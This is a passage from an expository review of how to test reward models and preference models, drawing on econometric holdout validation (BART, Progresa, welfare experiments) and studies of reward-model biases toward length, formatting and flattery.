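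The team tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model (GPT-4o-mini) prompted with a real person's survey responses and asked how likely that person would be to prefer one answer to another. It fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. On 43,834 pairs of answers, the standard reward model disagreed with that average about 12% of the time, and the sign estimator about 8%. When the team exaggerated the differences between people, these rates rose to 18% and 11%.

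Sorting people into two groups with separate reward models worked better than using one group, but three or five groups did worse than two, perhaps because each group had too little data. The sign estimator beat all of these without data on who made each judgment. The simulated utilities were not symmetric, so the method seems to tolerate some violation of its main assumption. The simulation doesn't show how asymmetric real annotators' utilities are, and a language model imitating survey respondents may understate strong minority views.

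Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, instead adjusts a shared reward model for each annotator. The method uses PRISM, which includes ratings from 0 to 100 and records who gave them. For each of 1,394 people, Raj fits a straight line that predicts their ratings from the reward model's scores, then pulls that line towards the average line, more strongly for people whose own line is estimated less precisely. On ratings not used for fitting, the typical error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Without the pull towards the average, it was 23.7 points.

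The accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without the adjustment, because a rising straight line never changes which of two answers scores higher. A benchmark that measures only accuracy would therefore miss the improvement. The adjustment also can't represent two annotators who want different answers. Much of the gain appeared even when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, which suggests that it came from some people giving higher ratings than others. The result is good evidence that annotators use rating scales differently, but weak evidence about whether they have different preferences.

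### The logistic curve

The remaining assumption concerns the link, the curve that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. A developer can check a reward model's calibration by grouping held-out comparisons with similar predictions and counting how often annotators chose the favoured answer. Suppose the model predicts an 88% chance of that choice for each of 1,000 pairs, but annotators make it only 800 times. The standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the 8-point shortfall is far too large to be chance.

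Good calibration doesn't show that the link is right. Suppose annotators answer at random 20% of the time and follow the logistic formula otherwise. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores the random answers will shrink the gaps, and it will shrink the large ones most:

| True reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | Gap the model infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.8 |
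| 5 | 89% | 2.1 |

If the model can assign any gap to each pair, its predictions will match every share in the table. But the policy trained on it will treat an answer that is 5 points worse much like one that is 3 points worse, which could matter a great deal if the first answer is dangerous and the second is only dull.

The error appears when gaps must add up, as in the earlier test with three answers. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, and B is 3 points better than C. The model infers gaps of 1.4 and 1.8, which add to about 3.2, so it predicts that 96% will prefer A to C, but only 89% do. To test the link, a developer therefore needs several comparisons that share answers, including some with large gaps.

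### Fitting without a known link

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) estimates the link function from the data instead of choosing one in advance. The method assumes only that the chance of preferring one answer rises with its reward advantage. As in DPO, the trained policy implies the reward gaps, which depend on how much more or less often it gives each answer than the starting model does.

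Kallus describes three ways to find the policy. The first fits the best rising curve for each candidate policy and keeps the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. The second estimates the curve by averaging the choices on pairs with similar implied gaps, and updates the estimate as the policy changes. The third needs no curve and instead compares two pairs at a time, checking that the choice is more likely to match the direction of the implied gap in the pair where that gap is larger.

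Kallus shows that even if the curve is unknown, the gaps between rewards can be determined up to a constant factor when there are at least three answers and the comparisons are varied enough. A developer could try to stretch the gaps and bend the curve to compensate, but unless all the gaps are stretched by the same factor, the gaps among three answers no longer add up. The remaining factor doesn't matter if the developer fixes in advance how far the policy may move from the starting model.

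In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus drew choices from a known link that was logistic at first and then became less so. All the methods did well at first, but DPO's policies earned less and less reward as the link changed. The averaging method did best throughout. The method that fits a rising curve did less well but was barely affected by the change. The method that compares pairs got worse because the version Kallus ran used a logistic loss.

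A developer can also check the usual assumption by plotting the estimated curve against the logistic one. But Kallus still assumes that the same curve applies to every comparison, so the estimated curve would not help if annotators judged poems less consistently than programs, or if some of them disliked an answer that others wanted.

### Comparing two neural networks

A Hausman test could formally check whether the link is logistic. It would compare the weights of an ordinary reward model, which assumes a logistic link, with those of a model fitted without that assumption. If the assumption is right, the two sets of weights should be similar, and the ordinary model's should be more precise. If it is wrong, the weights should differ. Hausman and McFadden made this kind of comparison for choices of clothes dryers.

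Comparing weights in this way is uninformative for neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the scores, so two training runs on the same data can end with very different weights and nearly identical rewards. As Liu and colleagues point out, preference comparisons identify only the directions in weight space that affect differences in reward.

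A developer could compare the two models' predicted gaps between answers instead of their weights. This adapts the Hausman test, and there seem to be no published applications to reward models. The developer would choose a few dozen pairs of answers in advance and put both models' gaps on the same scale, for instance by dividing each model's gaps by their typical size. Suppose the models then give gaps of 1.0 and 1.4 for one pair. The developer retrains both models on, say, 50 resampled versions of the data and finds that the difference between their gaps typically varies by 0.15. The difference of 0.4 is then 2.7 times its standard error.

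Retraining on resampled data replaces the formula V_A − V_C, which assumes that the ordinary model uses the data as efficiently as possible. That isn't guaranteed for neural networks trained with early stopping and other adjustments. The resampled runs should also start from different random seeds, so that ordinary variation between training runs isn't mistaken for a failure of the link. Retraining a large reward model takes a lot of computation. A developer could keep most of the network fixed and retrain only the final layer, but the test would then apply only to that layer's fit.

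### Choosing between rival models

Sometimes neither of two models is a special case of the other. Knox and colleagues' two rules are an example, since annotators might compare segments of behaviour by total reward or by regret. For such cases, economists use a test that Quang Vuong published in 1989. For each comparison, the analyst takes the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to the recorded choice and subtracts one from the other. The statistic is

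z = √N × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

If the models are equally close to the truth, z is roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that on 10,000 comparisons the regret model's average loss is 0.004 lower than the other model's, and the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.15. Then z is 2.7, and a value that far from zero would occur less than 1% of the time if the models were equally close.

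Vuong's original version uses the data the models were fitted to, and analysts often subtract a penalty for extra parameters. Counting parameters is of little use for neural networks, so using held-out comparisons makes more sense. The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If 500 annotators made 20 judgments each, and the differences had a correlation of 0.1 within each annotator's judgments, z would fall from 2.7 to about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

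The test is poor at distinguishing models that make nearly the same predictions. The logistic and normal curves differ by at most about 1 percentage point when their scales are matched, so choosing between Bradley–Terry and probit would usually take a great many judgments. A significant result shows only that one model is closer to the truth than the other, and both may be badly wrong.

The word-counting and fact-counting reward models are an extreme case. On the original comparisons, they give every choice the same probability, so every difference is zero and the statistic is undefined.

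## How have economists tested preference models on choices held out from estimation?

When models agree on every recorded choice, an economist needs choices that people made under other conditions to tell the models apart. Galiani and Pantano write that machine learning researchers hold out a representative sample, while structural econometricians hold out people who faced different incentives. For example, an economist could estimate how people trade income against leisure in a group that neither pays tax nor receives benefits. The economist would then add taxes and benefits to the model and compare the hours it predicts with the hours worked by people who faced them.

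Testing a model on a representative holdout sample can show whether it has fitted noise in its data, but not whether it attributes to people's preferences an effect of the conditions in which they chose.

### The forecast for a new railway

The best-known test used BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit railway. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before it opened and interviewed them again in 1975. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) recalls that the official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while the team's model predicted 6.3%. The actual share was 6.2%. Melvin Webber, a colleague who also studied BART's effects, reports in ACCESS Magazine that BART itself had forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, about twice the actual 131,400.

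*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives a less favorable account. Train fitted a logit model to the choices 771 commuters made before BART opened, when they could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. To predict what commuters would do once BART was running, Train calculated the times and costs of reaching it on foot, by bus and by car. Train assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus in every respect the data didn't measure. The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) makes it easy to add options to a logit model in this way.

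| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The model predicted a total BART share of 12.3% of trips, but the actual share was 6.8%. Train then repeated the comparison without the option of walking to BART and without the four commuters who had chosen it. The predicted share was then 6.3% and the actual share 6.2%. McFadden reports these same two figures, and his figures for cars and buses also match Train's second comparison to one decimal place. The famous result therefore probably leaves out the option that the model got most wrong. Luck also played a part, since the actual share in a sample of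 about 630 commuters has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport.

Train considered IIA as one possible cause of the errors, since a bus and a train that people reach on foot may be close substitutes, like the red and blue buses. But two models that did not assume IIA across all the options still overpredicted public transport as a whole by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit model, so IIA could explain only part of the error.

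Train also fitted a model to choices from after the opening. He found no detectable difference between how commuters valued a minute on BART and a minute on a bus, so the preferences that the old model had measured seemed to carry over. But walking to BART was much less popular than its times and costs implied, so it must have had some drawback that the data didn't measure and that walking to a bus didn't share.

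The walking times to bus stops were also wrong. They came from a simulated network for 1980 that included bus lines that did not exist in 1975, so they were probably too short. That would explain why the model still predicted too many bus trips in the second comparison. Train called the diagnosis tentative, but it shows why a failed forecast needs investigation. A model can measure preferences correctly and still mispredict because a new option has an unmeasured feature or because the input data are wrong.

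### Experiments with one group held out

BART changed the options for the whole region at once, whereas a randomised experiment gives a new option only to people chosen by lottery. According to *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023), David Wise was the first economist to use such an experiment as a holdout, in 1985. A housing experiment had offered a rent subsidy to randomly selected eligible families. Wise fitted a model of housing demand only to the families without the subsidy, used it to forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with the effect measured in the experiment.

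Few economists took up the idea until Todd and Wolpin published a study of Progresa in 2006. This Mexican programme paid poor rural families when their children attended school regularly, and the benefits averaged about a quarter of family income. The government had randomly assigned 506 villages to get the programme or go without it. After a year, attendance was 5 to 15 percentage points higher in the programme villages, depending on the children's age and sex. Todd and Wolpin set aside the families who had received the subsidy and fitted their model to families who had not.

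It may seem impossible to learn the effect of a subsidy from people who never received one. But school already had a price, because a child at school could not earn a wage. Write y for the parents' income, w for the child's wage and s for the subsidy. The family has

y + s if the child goes to school

y + w = (y + s) + (w − s) if the child works

A family with income y and a child who could earn w, if offered a subsidy s for sending the child to school, faces the same budget as an unsubsidised family with income y + s and a child who could earn w − s. Suppose the parents earn 100 a week, the child could earn 30 and the subsidy is 20. The family can have 120 with the child at school or 130 with the child at work. An unsubsidised family with an income of 120 and a child who could earn 10 has the same two choices. If 60% of unsubsidised families with an income of 100 and a child's wage of 30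 send their child to school, and 80% of those with an income of 120 and a child's wage of 10 do, the predicted effect of the subsidy is 20 percentage points.

This prediction assumes that the two kinds of family have the same unobserved tastes on average, and that families care only about the money and feel neither pride nor shame at taking part in the programme. In Todd and Wolpin's full model, a couple decided each year whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 would go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay.

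The model predicted that without Progresa, girls would complete an average of 6.29 years of school and boys 6.42. It predicted that the programme would add about half a year, close to what other researchers had estimated without a structural model. A much simpler model, published by Phillippe Leite and colleagues in 2015, treated each child's schooling as a separate decision and ignored the future. It also gave reliable forecasts for Progresa and a similar programme in Ecuador, so an elaborate model was not essential for predicting attendance.

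Todd and Wolpin then used their model to predict the effects of a different payment schedule. The experiment had tested only one, because Mexican law did not allow the government to offer different payments to different eligible families. Almost all children attended grades three to five anyway. The model predicted that dropping the payments for those grades and raising those for grades six to nine by about 45% would cost roughly the same. It also predicted that the share completing ninth grade would rise by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys, although slightly fewer children would complete sixth grade. Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago fitted a different model to both groups of villages and also predicted large gains for older children. The agreement between the two models is some reassurance, but neither team compared this prediction with families' choices under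 the new schedule.

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan held out the control group of an experiment in their 2012 study of teacher absence in rural India. In 60 of 120 schools, chosen at random, teachers had to take time-stamped photographs of themselves with their students at the start and end of each day, and their pay depended on these photographs. Teachers got the standard salary for 20 days' attendance in a month, and each day above or below 20 raised or lowered it by 5%, with deductions for at most ten days. Teachers in the other schools got the standard salary and were checked only occasionally.

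The researchers fitted their model to the teachers with cameras and predicted the attendance of those without. The first group had received both the pay scheme and the camera, so the predictions tested whether monitoring itself had made teachers come to work. If it had, the model would have overestimated teachers' willingness to work and predicted too much attendance in the other schools. The predictions were accurate, and the researchers concluded that the cameras had added little to the effect of the pay. According to the model, a different pay scheme would achieve the same attendance for 22% less.

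However, the team had tried several versions of the model and used the held-out teachers to choose among them. Two versions did about equally well. The chosen version's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the team had committed to one version in advance.

### Forecasts that failed

In a 2013 paper, Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio studied the same Mexican programme after it had spread to cities. They asked whether the Engel curve, a standard model of food demand, could have predicted the programme's effect on what families ate. The curve relates the share of a family's spending that goes on food to its total spending. For most families, the share falls as total spending rises. If a family's total spending rose from 100 to 120, its food spending might rise from 60 to 66, so the share would fall from 60% to 55%.

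The fitted curve had this shape, so it predicted that families receiving the cash would spend a smaller share on food. They spent a larger share than similar families elsewhere. The curve correctly predicted that they would buy more high-protein food, but underestimated the increase. When the researchers fitted the curve separately to these families' spending before and after the programme, its parameters differed considerably, so the curve was not structural for this intervention.

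Angelucci and Attanasio suspected the reason was who received the money. The programme paid mothers, but the model treated each household as a single person who would spend an extra peso the same way whoever received it. If the parents want different things, paying the mother may give her more say over the shopping. In households headed by single women, where no such bargaining takes place, the parameters stayed stable, which supports this explanation. The calculation with y + s and w − s would fail in the same way, because it also treats a subsidy as equivalent to any other income.

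Choi (2018) tested a model of work and welfare against an experiment in Minnesota, and it also failed. At the time of the experiment, American welfare recipients lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar they earned, but a randomly chosen group in the experiment lost only 62 cents. Choi fitted six versions of the model to the families under the old rule, and some fitted their behaviour very well. But the six versions predicted that the new rule would reduce hours of work slightly or even increase them, while the experiment showed a substantial reduction.

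A model can predict well in one place and poorly in another. Jeremy Lise, Shannon Seitz and Jeffrey Smith (2015) used a Canadian experiment that offered some long-term welfare recipients an earnings supplement for up to three years if they found full-time work within twelve months. They fitted a job search model to data on people who were not offered the supplement, then used it to predict how quickly those who were offered it would move from welfare into work. The predictions were very good in British Columbia, but in New Brunswick the model predicted more movement than occurred. To match the New Brunswick data, they had to assume that looking for a job took more effort there than in British Columbia.

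Galiani and Pantano cite this study simply as a success. The published record may also overstate how well such models perform because an economist who can see the held-out choices can revise a model that fails, and may never report the failed versions.

### Why random assignment matters

Choi also used the Minnesota model to predict the results of a similar experiment in Vermont. The model predicted that more people would go on welfare, but participation did not change. This failure is harder to interpret than the one in Minnesota, because people in Vermont may have differed in ways that the data didn't record.

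Galiani and Pantano argue that structural models are best at predicting what the same people would have done, at the same time and place, under different conditions. They use an example similar to this one. Suppose there are two types of people, and a new rule would lead 60% of one type and 20% of the other to take a job. Then 40% of people would take a job in a state where the types are equally common, but only 28% would in a state where a fifth of people are of the first type. An economist who knew each type's preferences exactly but mistook one state's mix for the other's would be off by 12 percentage points.

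Random assignment makes that comparison possible. Apart from chance, the two groups have the same mix of tastes and live through the same events. Todd and Wolpin say that if a model fitted to one group mispredicts the other, the researcher knows the model is at fault. In Minnesota, for instance, Choi could not attribute the misprediction to the local labour market.

Without randomisation, a successful forecast is still informative, but a failed one is ambiguous. In 2007, Michael Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of work, welfare, marriage and fertility to data from several American states and held out Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower. They judged the model's forecasts for Texas more plausible than those of a purely statistical model. Galiani and Pantano point out that if the forecasts had been poor, nobody could have said whether the model was wrong or Texas was different.

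Holdout data can also come from another period. In 1989 Quebec raised the average monthly welfare benefit for people under 30 from $185 to $507. Jorgen Hansen and Xingfei Liu (2015) fitted a model to data on single men from the 1986 census, and it predicted the resulting fall in employment and rise in welfare use. If the prediction had failed, the reason could have been a change in the economy after 1986 rather than a flaw in the model.

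These holdouts have an advantage over many experiments because their conditions can differ more from those in the estimation data. Keane and Wolpin chose Texas because its benefits lay far outside the range in the data they had fitted. An experiment usually tests one change of a size that somebody was willing to pay for, and a model that predicts its effect correctly may still fail on a larger change.

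### The dispute over structural models

Many economists have doubted that models of this kind are worth the effort, partly because of a 1986 study by Robert LaLonde. He tested whether standard non-experimental methods could reproduce the effect of a job training programme as measured by a randomised experiment. The methods gave widely different estimates, many of them far from the experimental one. They were not structural models, but Todd and Wolpin say the result helped turn economists towards experiments and away from formal models of behaviour.

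Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke made the best-known case for this change in 2010, when they wrote of a "credibility revolution". Galiani and Pantano defend structural models but draw on this criticism when they list the approach's weaknesses. One weakness is that some early studies relied on doubtful assumptions for identification and barely discussed them. For example, to estimate a simple model of who works, an economist needs a variable that affects wages but not how much people dislike working. Economists often used education, although people who stay in education longer may well feel differently about work.

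Structural models also depend heavily on the mathematical form the economist assumes. Suppose a subsidy of 20 raises school attendance by 10 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a subsidy of 40 will raise attendance by 20 points. If it levels off, the larger subsidy might raise attendance by only 12. Both curves fit the data, so if the government wants to know the effect of the larger subsidy, the answer depends on which curve the economist chooses. Because these models take so long to program and run, economists often try only a few alternatives, so sceptics can't tell how much the results depend on such choices.

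The usual reply is that an experiment alone can't answer the government's question either, since it measures only the effects of the programme that was run. Galiani and Pantano accept much of the criticism and propose using experiments to address it. If a lottery gives some people a wage subsidy, the economist no longer needs to assume that education has no effect on the dislike of work. If the model correctly predicts the behaviour of a group that faced conditions outside the range of the fitting data, that is some evidence for the assumed curve.

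It is difficult to both estimate a model and test it with an experiment that has only two groups, because some quantities can only be estimated from people who were offered the programme. For example, if some people are ashamed to claim welfare, an economist can estimate the strength of that feeling from the number who are eligible and don't claim. An economist who fitted the model only to people without the programme would have to guess. This is a reason to fit the model to the treated group and hold out the control group.

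With three groups, an economist can fit a model to two and test it on the third. In Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, some families in public housing got a rent voucher they could use only in neighbourhoods with a poverty rate below 10%, some got an unrestricted voucher, and some got no voucher. Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Pantano (2015) modelled how families in Boston would choose among 585 neighbourhoods. They fitted the model to the families with restricted vouchers and those with none, and it successfully predicted the moves of the 172 families with unrestricted vouchers.

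The team then used the model to predict the effects of other poverty limits. It predicted that with a 20% limit, more families would use the voucher, and families would on the whole live in less poor neighbourhoods, than with the 10% limit. The holdout gives some support to this prediction because a 20% limit lies between the 10% limit and no limit. It would give less support to a prediction about, say, doubling the value of the voucher.

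### Who may see the held-out data?

Holding out data makes a model less precise because it is fitted to fewer choices. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, asked when holding out data is worth this loss of precision. In their example, a government has tried a school subsidy at one level and wants to predict the effect of a higher one. It hires two economists, each with a different structural model.

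If the economists report honestly, the government should let them use all the data. Each would calculate how probable the full data are under their model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This measure, the marginal likelihood, rewards a good fit but penalises flexibility. The government would use it to weight the two models' predictions. Under the example's assumptions, this procedure minimises the expected squared error, and holding out some of the data could only discard information.

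The argument changes if the economists are rewarded for a good fit and can adjust their models after seeing the data. Schorfheide and Wolpin call such adjustment data mining. In their example, each model assumes that the subsidy affects schooling in the same way as some family characteristic, such as the child's wage, so the economist can learn about the subsidy from differences in wages. But this assumption also limits how closely the model can fit, so an economist who wants a better score will drop it and choose new starting assumptions that suit the data. The penalty for flexibility doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the final version of the model, not to the search that led to it.

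After this adjustment, the estimated effect of the subsidy is roughly the simple difference between the treated and untreated groups. The government could have calculated that without the economists, so it learns almost nothing from their work.

A holdout removes the incentive to adjust the model in this way. The government gives the economists only some of the outcomes and asks each for a probability distribution for the effect that the full experiment measured. It scores each economist by the logarithm of the probability density their forecast gave to the true result. Under this rule, forecasters expect the highest score when they report what they believe. For example, someone who believes a yes-or-no event has a 70% chance expects a score of −0.61 from reporting 70%, but −0.76 from reporting 90%. An economist who can't see the held-out outcomes therefore expects to do best by reporting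 what their original model implies. After using the scores to decide which model to use, the government releases the rest of the data so that the economists can estimate the parameters more precisely.

Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated an experiment with 500 subsidised and 500 unsubsidised people, in which the government was considering doubling the subsidy. When the economists saw all the data and mined it, the expected squared error was about 9.5 higher than under the ideal procedure. The excess was much smaller with a holdout, and smallest when the government withheld half of the outcomes and gave the economists only the treated group or only the control group. Withholding more made the economists' estimates too imprecise, and withholding less left too little data for the test.

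Even the best holdout picked the same model as the ideal procedure only a little under 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the benefit of holding out data came from stopping the economists abandoning the assumptions that made their models informative. The size of the benefit depends on the numbers in the example, which uses much simpler models than economists use in practice.

The result depends on the economists not being able to see the held-out data, but in the studies of Mexican schoolchildren and Indian teachers the researchers had both groups' data from the start. Schorfheide and Wolpin want holdouts to become standard practice when economists fit structural models to experiments, and hope that researchers would then keep the two samples apart. To make the separation more credible, Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues (2021) split their work into two papers. In the first,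 they estimated a model and committed to it before looking at the held-out data. They planned to report in the second how well the model had predicted those data.

Galiani and Pantano imagine going further with a full embargo, in which an institution or journal would keep the held-out data, run the researchers' code on them and reject the paper if the model failed. It would not show the researchers how the model had failed, to keep information about the data from leaking out.

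Galiani and Pantano see value in blind tests but doubt that an embargo on the held-out data would work. Other researchers need the data to replicate published results. Progress would also be slow if researchers learned only that a model had failed, and not whether it predicted too much schooling or too little. Each rejection would still reveal something about the data, and after enough of them the profession would know roughly what the data look like. Since an embargo would only delay this, Galiani and Pantano would rather let researchers see the held-out data, revise the model, and repeat until it fits both samples.

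This reply is persuasive when the alternative is to learn nothing from a failure. But if a researcher keeps revising a model until it fits the held-out group, the fit is weaker evidence that the model is right. Suppose a researcher tries 20 wrong models, and each has an independent 10% chance of fitting the held-out group by luck. The probability that at least one fits is 88%. Galiani and Pantano acknowledge that the held-out data in their procedure help to choose the form of the model, and that economists still have to work out how this affects the standard errors. A researcher who revises a model in this way needs to test the final version on another group that played no part in the revisions.

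Public benchmarks for reward models have the same weakness. A developer can download the pairs, score many versions of a reward model and publish the best result, even without training on the benchmark's prompts. Suppose 50 versions each have a true accuracy of 80% on such pairs. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, the best would score about 83% by luck if their errors were independent, and somewhat less if they tended to fail on the same pairs. A benchmark owner could keep the pairs secret and limit how often each developer may submit a model, but this is a form of embargo and has the drawbacks that Galiani and Pantano describe.

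## Can a reward model predict choices under conditions it was not fitted to?

Economists fit a model without data from people who faced a different tax or railway, then test whether it predicts those people's choices. For a reward model, the conditions that matter are those that will arise when it is used to train a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists new lengths, styles, formats and loopholes among them. Before that training begins, a developer can write answers of these kinds, ask people to compare them, and check whether the reward model predicted their choices.

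Few published studies do all of this. Many change the answers and rescore them, but most of those don't measure what people think of the changed answers.

### Designing the holdout

The developer first picks a dimension along which training will probably push the answers, such as length, formatting or flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that some forms of flattery grow stronger after training on preferences. Quality is another candidate, since it may rise beyond anything in the data. A developer with no clear guess can score 64 answers to each prompt with the reward model and compare the highest-scoring ones with ordinary answers.

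The next step is to keep such cases out of the fitting data. To test length, the developer could fit the reward model only to answers under 300 words and hold out the longer ones. To test quality, the developer could fit it to answers from weaker language models and hold out answers from stronger ones. Testing a finished reward model on newly written answers of a kind missing from its data takes less work, but someone then has to check that the data contain no such answers.

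Finally, the developer assigns annotators at random to two groups. One group compares an original answer with a rival answer, and the other compares an edited version of the original with the same rival. Both groups get the same prompts and instructions in the same week. Before the comparisons begin, the developer writes down the share of choices that the reward model predicts for each group.

Showing annotators the original and edited versions side by side would take fewer judgments, but it would make the edit obvious. Users of the trained system will see the padded answer without the shorter one, so they may react more like annotators who never saw the original.

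### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has fitted a reward model to short answers and now pads some of them with sentences that repeat what the answer already said. The original answers win 50% of 1,000 comparisons with their rivals. The reward model scores the padded versions 0.49 higher, so it predicts that they will win 62%, but they win 51% of another 1,000 comparisons.

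The standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.022

or about 2 percentage points. The observed effect of 1 point is therefore compatible with no effect at all, but the predicted effect of 12 points is about five standard errors away from it. The reward model has failed.

The failure would matter in training. If τ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the original and the padded answer equally often, the trained policy will favour the padded one at odds of about 130 to 1. The annotators' choices imply a gap of 0.04, which would give odds of 1.5 to 1.

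A smaller error would be much harder to detect. If the reward model had predicted 54% and the true share were 51%, the developer would need about 4,400 judgments per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It therefore helps to pad the answers enough that the reward model predicts a large effect. Even if the prediction proved accurate, the test would support the reward model only for padding of roughly the amount tested.

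### Measuring how the score responds

To make the prediction, the developer needs to change one attribute of an answer and nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this with a language model that rewrites answers, but the rewriter makes other changes too. For instance, when it is told to alter only the opening of a film review, it also corrects the spelling.

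One way to isolate an attribute's effect on the score is to rewrite each answer twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. In one test, a misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by 2 points. The second rewrite began with a vowel again and also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had clean spelling, so comparing them correctly shows that the first letter makes no difference.

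The method works if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they affect the score separately from the attribute. These conditions seem reasonable for spelling but more doubtful for length, because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and choose what to drop to shorten it.

Reber and colleagues found that length affects the scores of several leading reward models much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. Part of the apparent effect came from other attributes that longer answers tend to have. The study also found that adding an attribute and removing it can change the score by different amounts, so a developer worried about padding should measure how scores change when short answers become longer.

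All of this describes only the reward model. If a longer answer scores half a point more, we still don't know whether people like it that much more, because no one asked them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also describes only the reward model. It tests explanations of the model's scores by adding a behaviour to the lower-scoring answer or removing it from the higher-scoring one, then rescoring with the same model.

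### Assuming what should not matter

Other studies test reward models against an assumption about how scores should respond, rather than against people's choices. *reWordBench* (2025) rewords RewardBench inputs in ways meant to preserve their meaning, or at least the ranking. Every top reward model it tested was brittle under minor rewording. Training reward models to be more consistent also led to better answers after alignment, according to automatic judges. *reWordBench* acknowledges that the paraphrases were not strictly guaranteed to keep the original meaning, and that human evaluation might have added something.

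Two studies use similar tests. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes pairs that a reward model ranks correctly and tries to reverse the ranking by paraphrasing or adding a sentence. A sentence added to the better answer might warn that it may be harmful, and one added to the worse answer might call it helpful and safe. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites only the preferred answer to remove formatting, wordiness or tone, then records how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes and whether the rejected answer ends up scoring higher.

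The Crome method, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), builds such assumptions into training. A language model produces pairs of answers in which one is better or worse on an attribute that should matter, and the reward model is trained to rank them. It also produces pairs that differ only in attributes that should not matter, and the reward model is trained to ignore those differences.

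*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models prefer correct answers regardless of style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt (*AdaJudge*, 2026; *Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the hard ones, the wrong answer is more elaborate than the correct one. Even the best reward models in 2024 averaged 46.6% on comparisons of this kind, which is worse than guessing. *RightDiff* counts 1,327 prompts, of which 529 are maths and only 129 are ordinary chat, where people's tastes in style probably matter most.

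*RMGAP* uses prompts that call for different styles to check for the opposite fault, a score that stays the same when it should change. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49.3% of the time.

These tests are cheap because they need no annotators. Some failures are also hard to defend on any view of what people want, such as when one harmless paraphrase reverses a ranking and another restores it. But an assumption about which changes should not matter can be wrong. For example, a warning that an answer may be harmful gives readers some reason to trust the answer less.

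Answer length is the clearest case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports on two ways of reducing its effect on reward models' scores, balancing the lengths in the data and scoring length separately. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Those reward models would have done better on a test that assumes length is irrelevant, but they became worse at predicting what people choose.

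### Asking people about the changed answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closest to the full design. They used the double-rewriting method to exaggerate one feature of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people compared the two versions of each answer, with 100 pairs per feature. They then checked four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, against the majority vote.

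The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. They disagreed least about lists, at 12.6%, and favoured the version with lists about as often as people did. A test based on the assumption that formatting should not matter would have counted this preference as a bias.

If people had no strong preference, the 39.4% overstates how wrong the reward models were. When 55% of people prefer one version, a majority of three will favour it only 57% of the time, so a reward model that ranked every such pair correctly would still disagree with 43% of the majorities. Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared how often reward models and people favoured the exaggerated version, which is less sensitive to this noise, and found an average difference of 20.5 percentage points. But that measure counts even a tiny lead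 in score as a full vote. A reward model that scored every padded answer 0.01 higher would favour padding 100% of the time while predicting that people would split almost evenly. To test the reward model's predictions, one would average its predicted probabilities and compare the result with the share of individual votes for the exaggerated version.

The team then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature. Disagreement fell to 32.5% on average, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not been overrating those two features, so the extra pairs caused an overcorrection. RewardBench scores barely moved, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed both the improvement and the damage. Once a developer has trained on edited answers of this kind, those answers can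 no longer serve as a holdout.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the conditions for human judges and measured the effect, but they did not test reward models this way. Practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better piece was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the data could hardly distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length.

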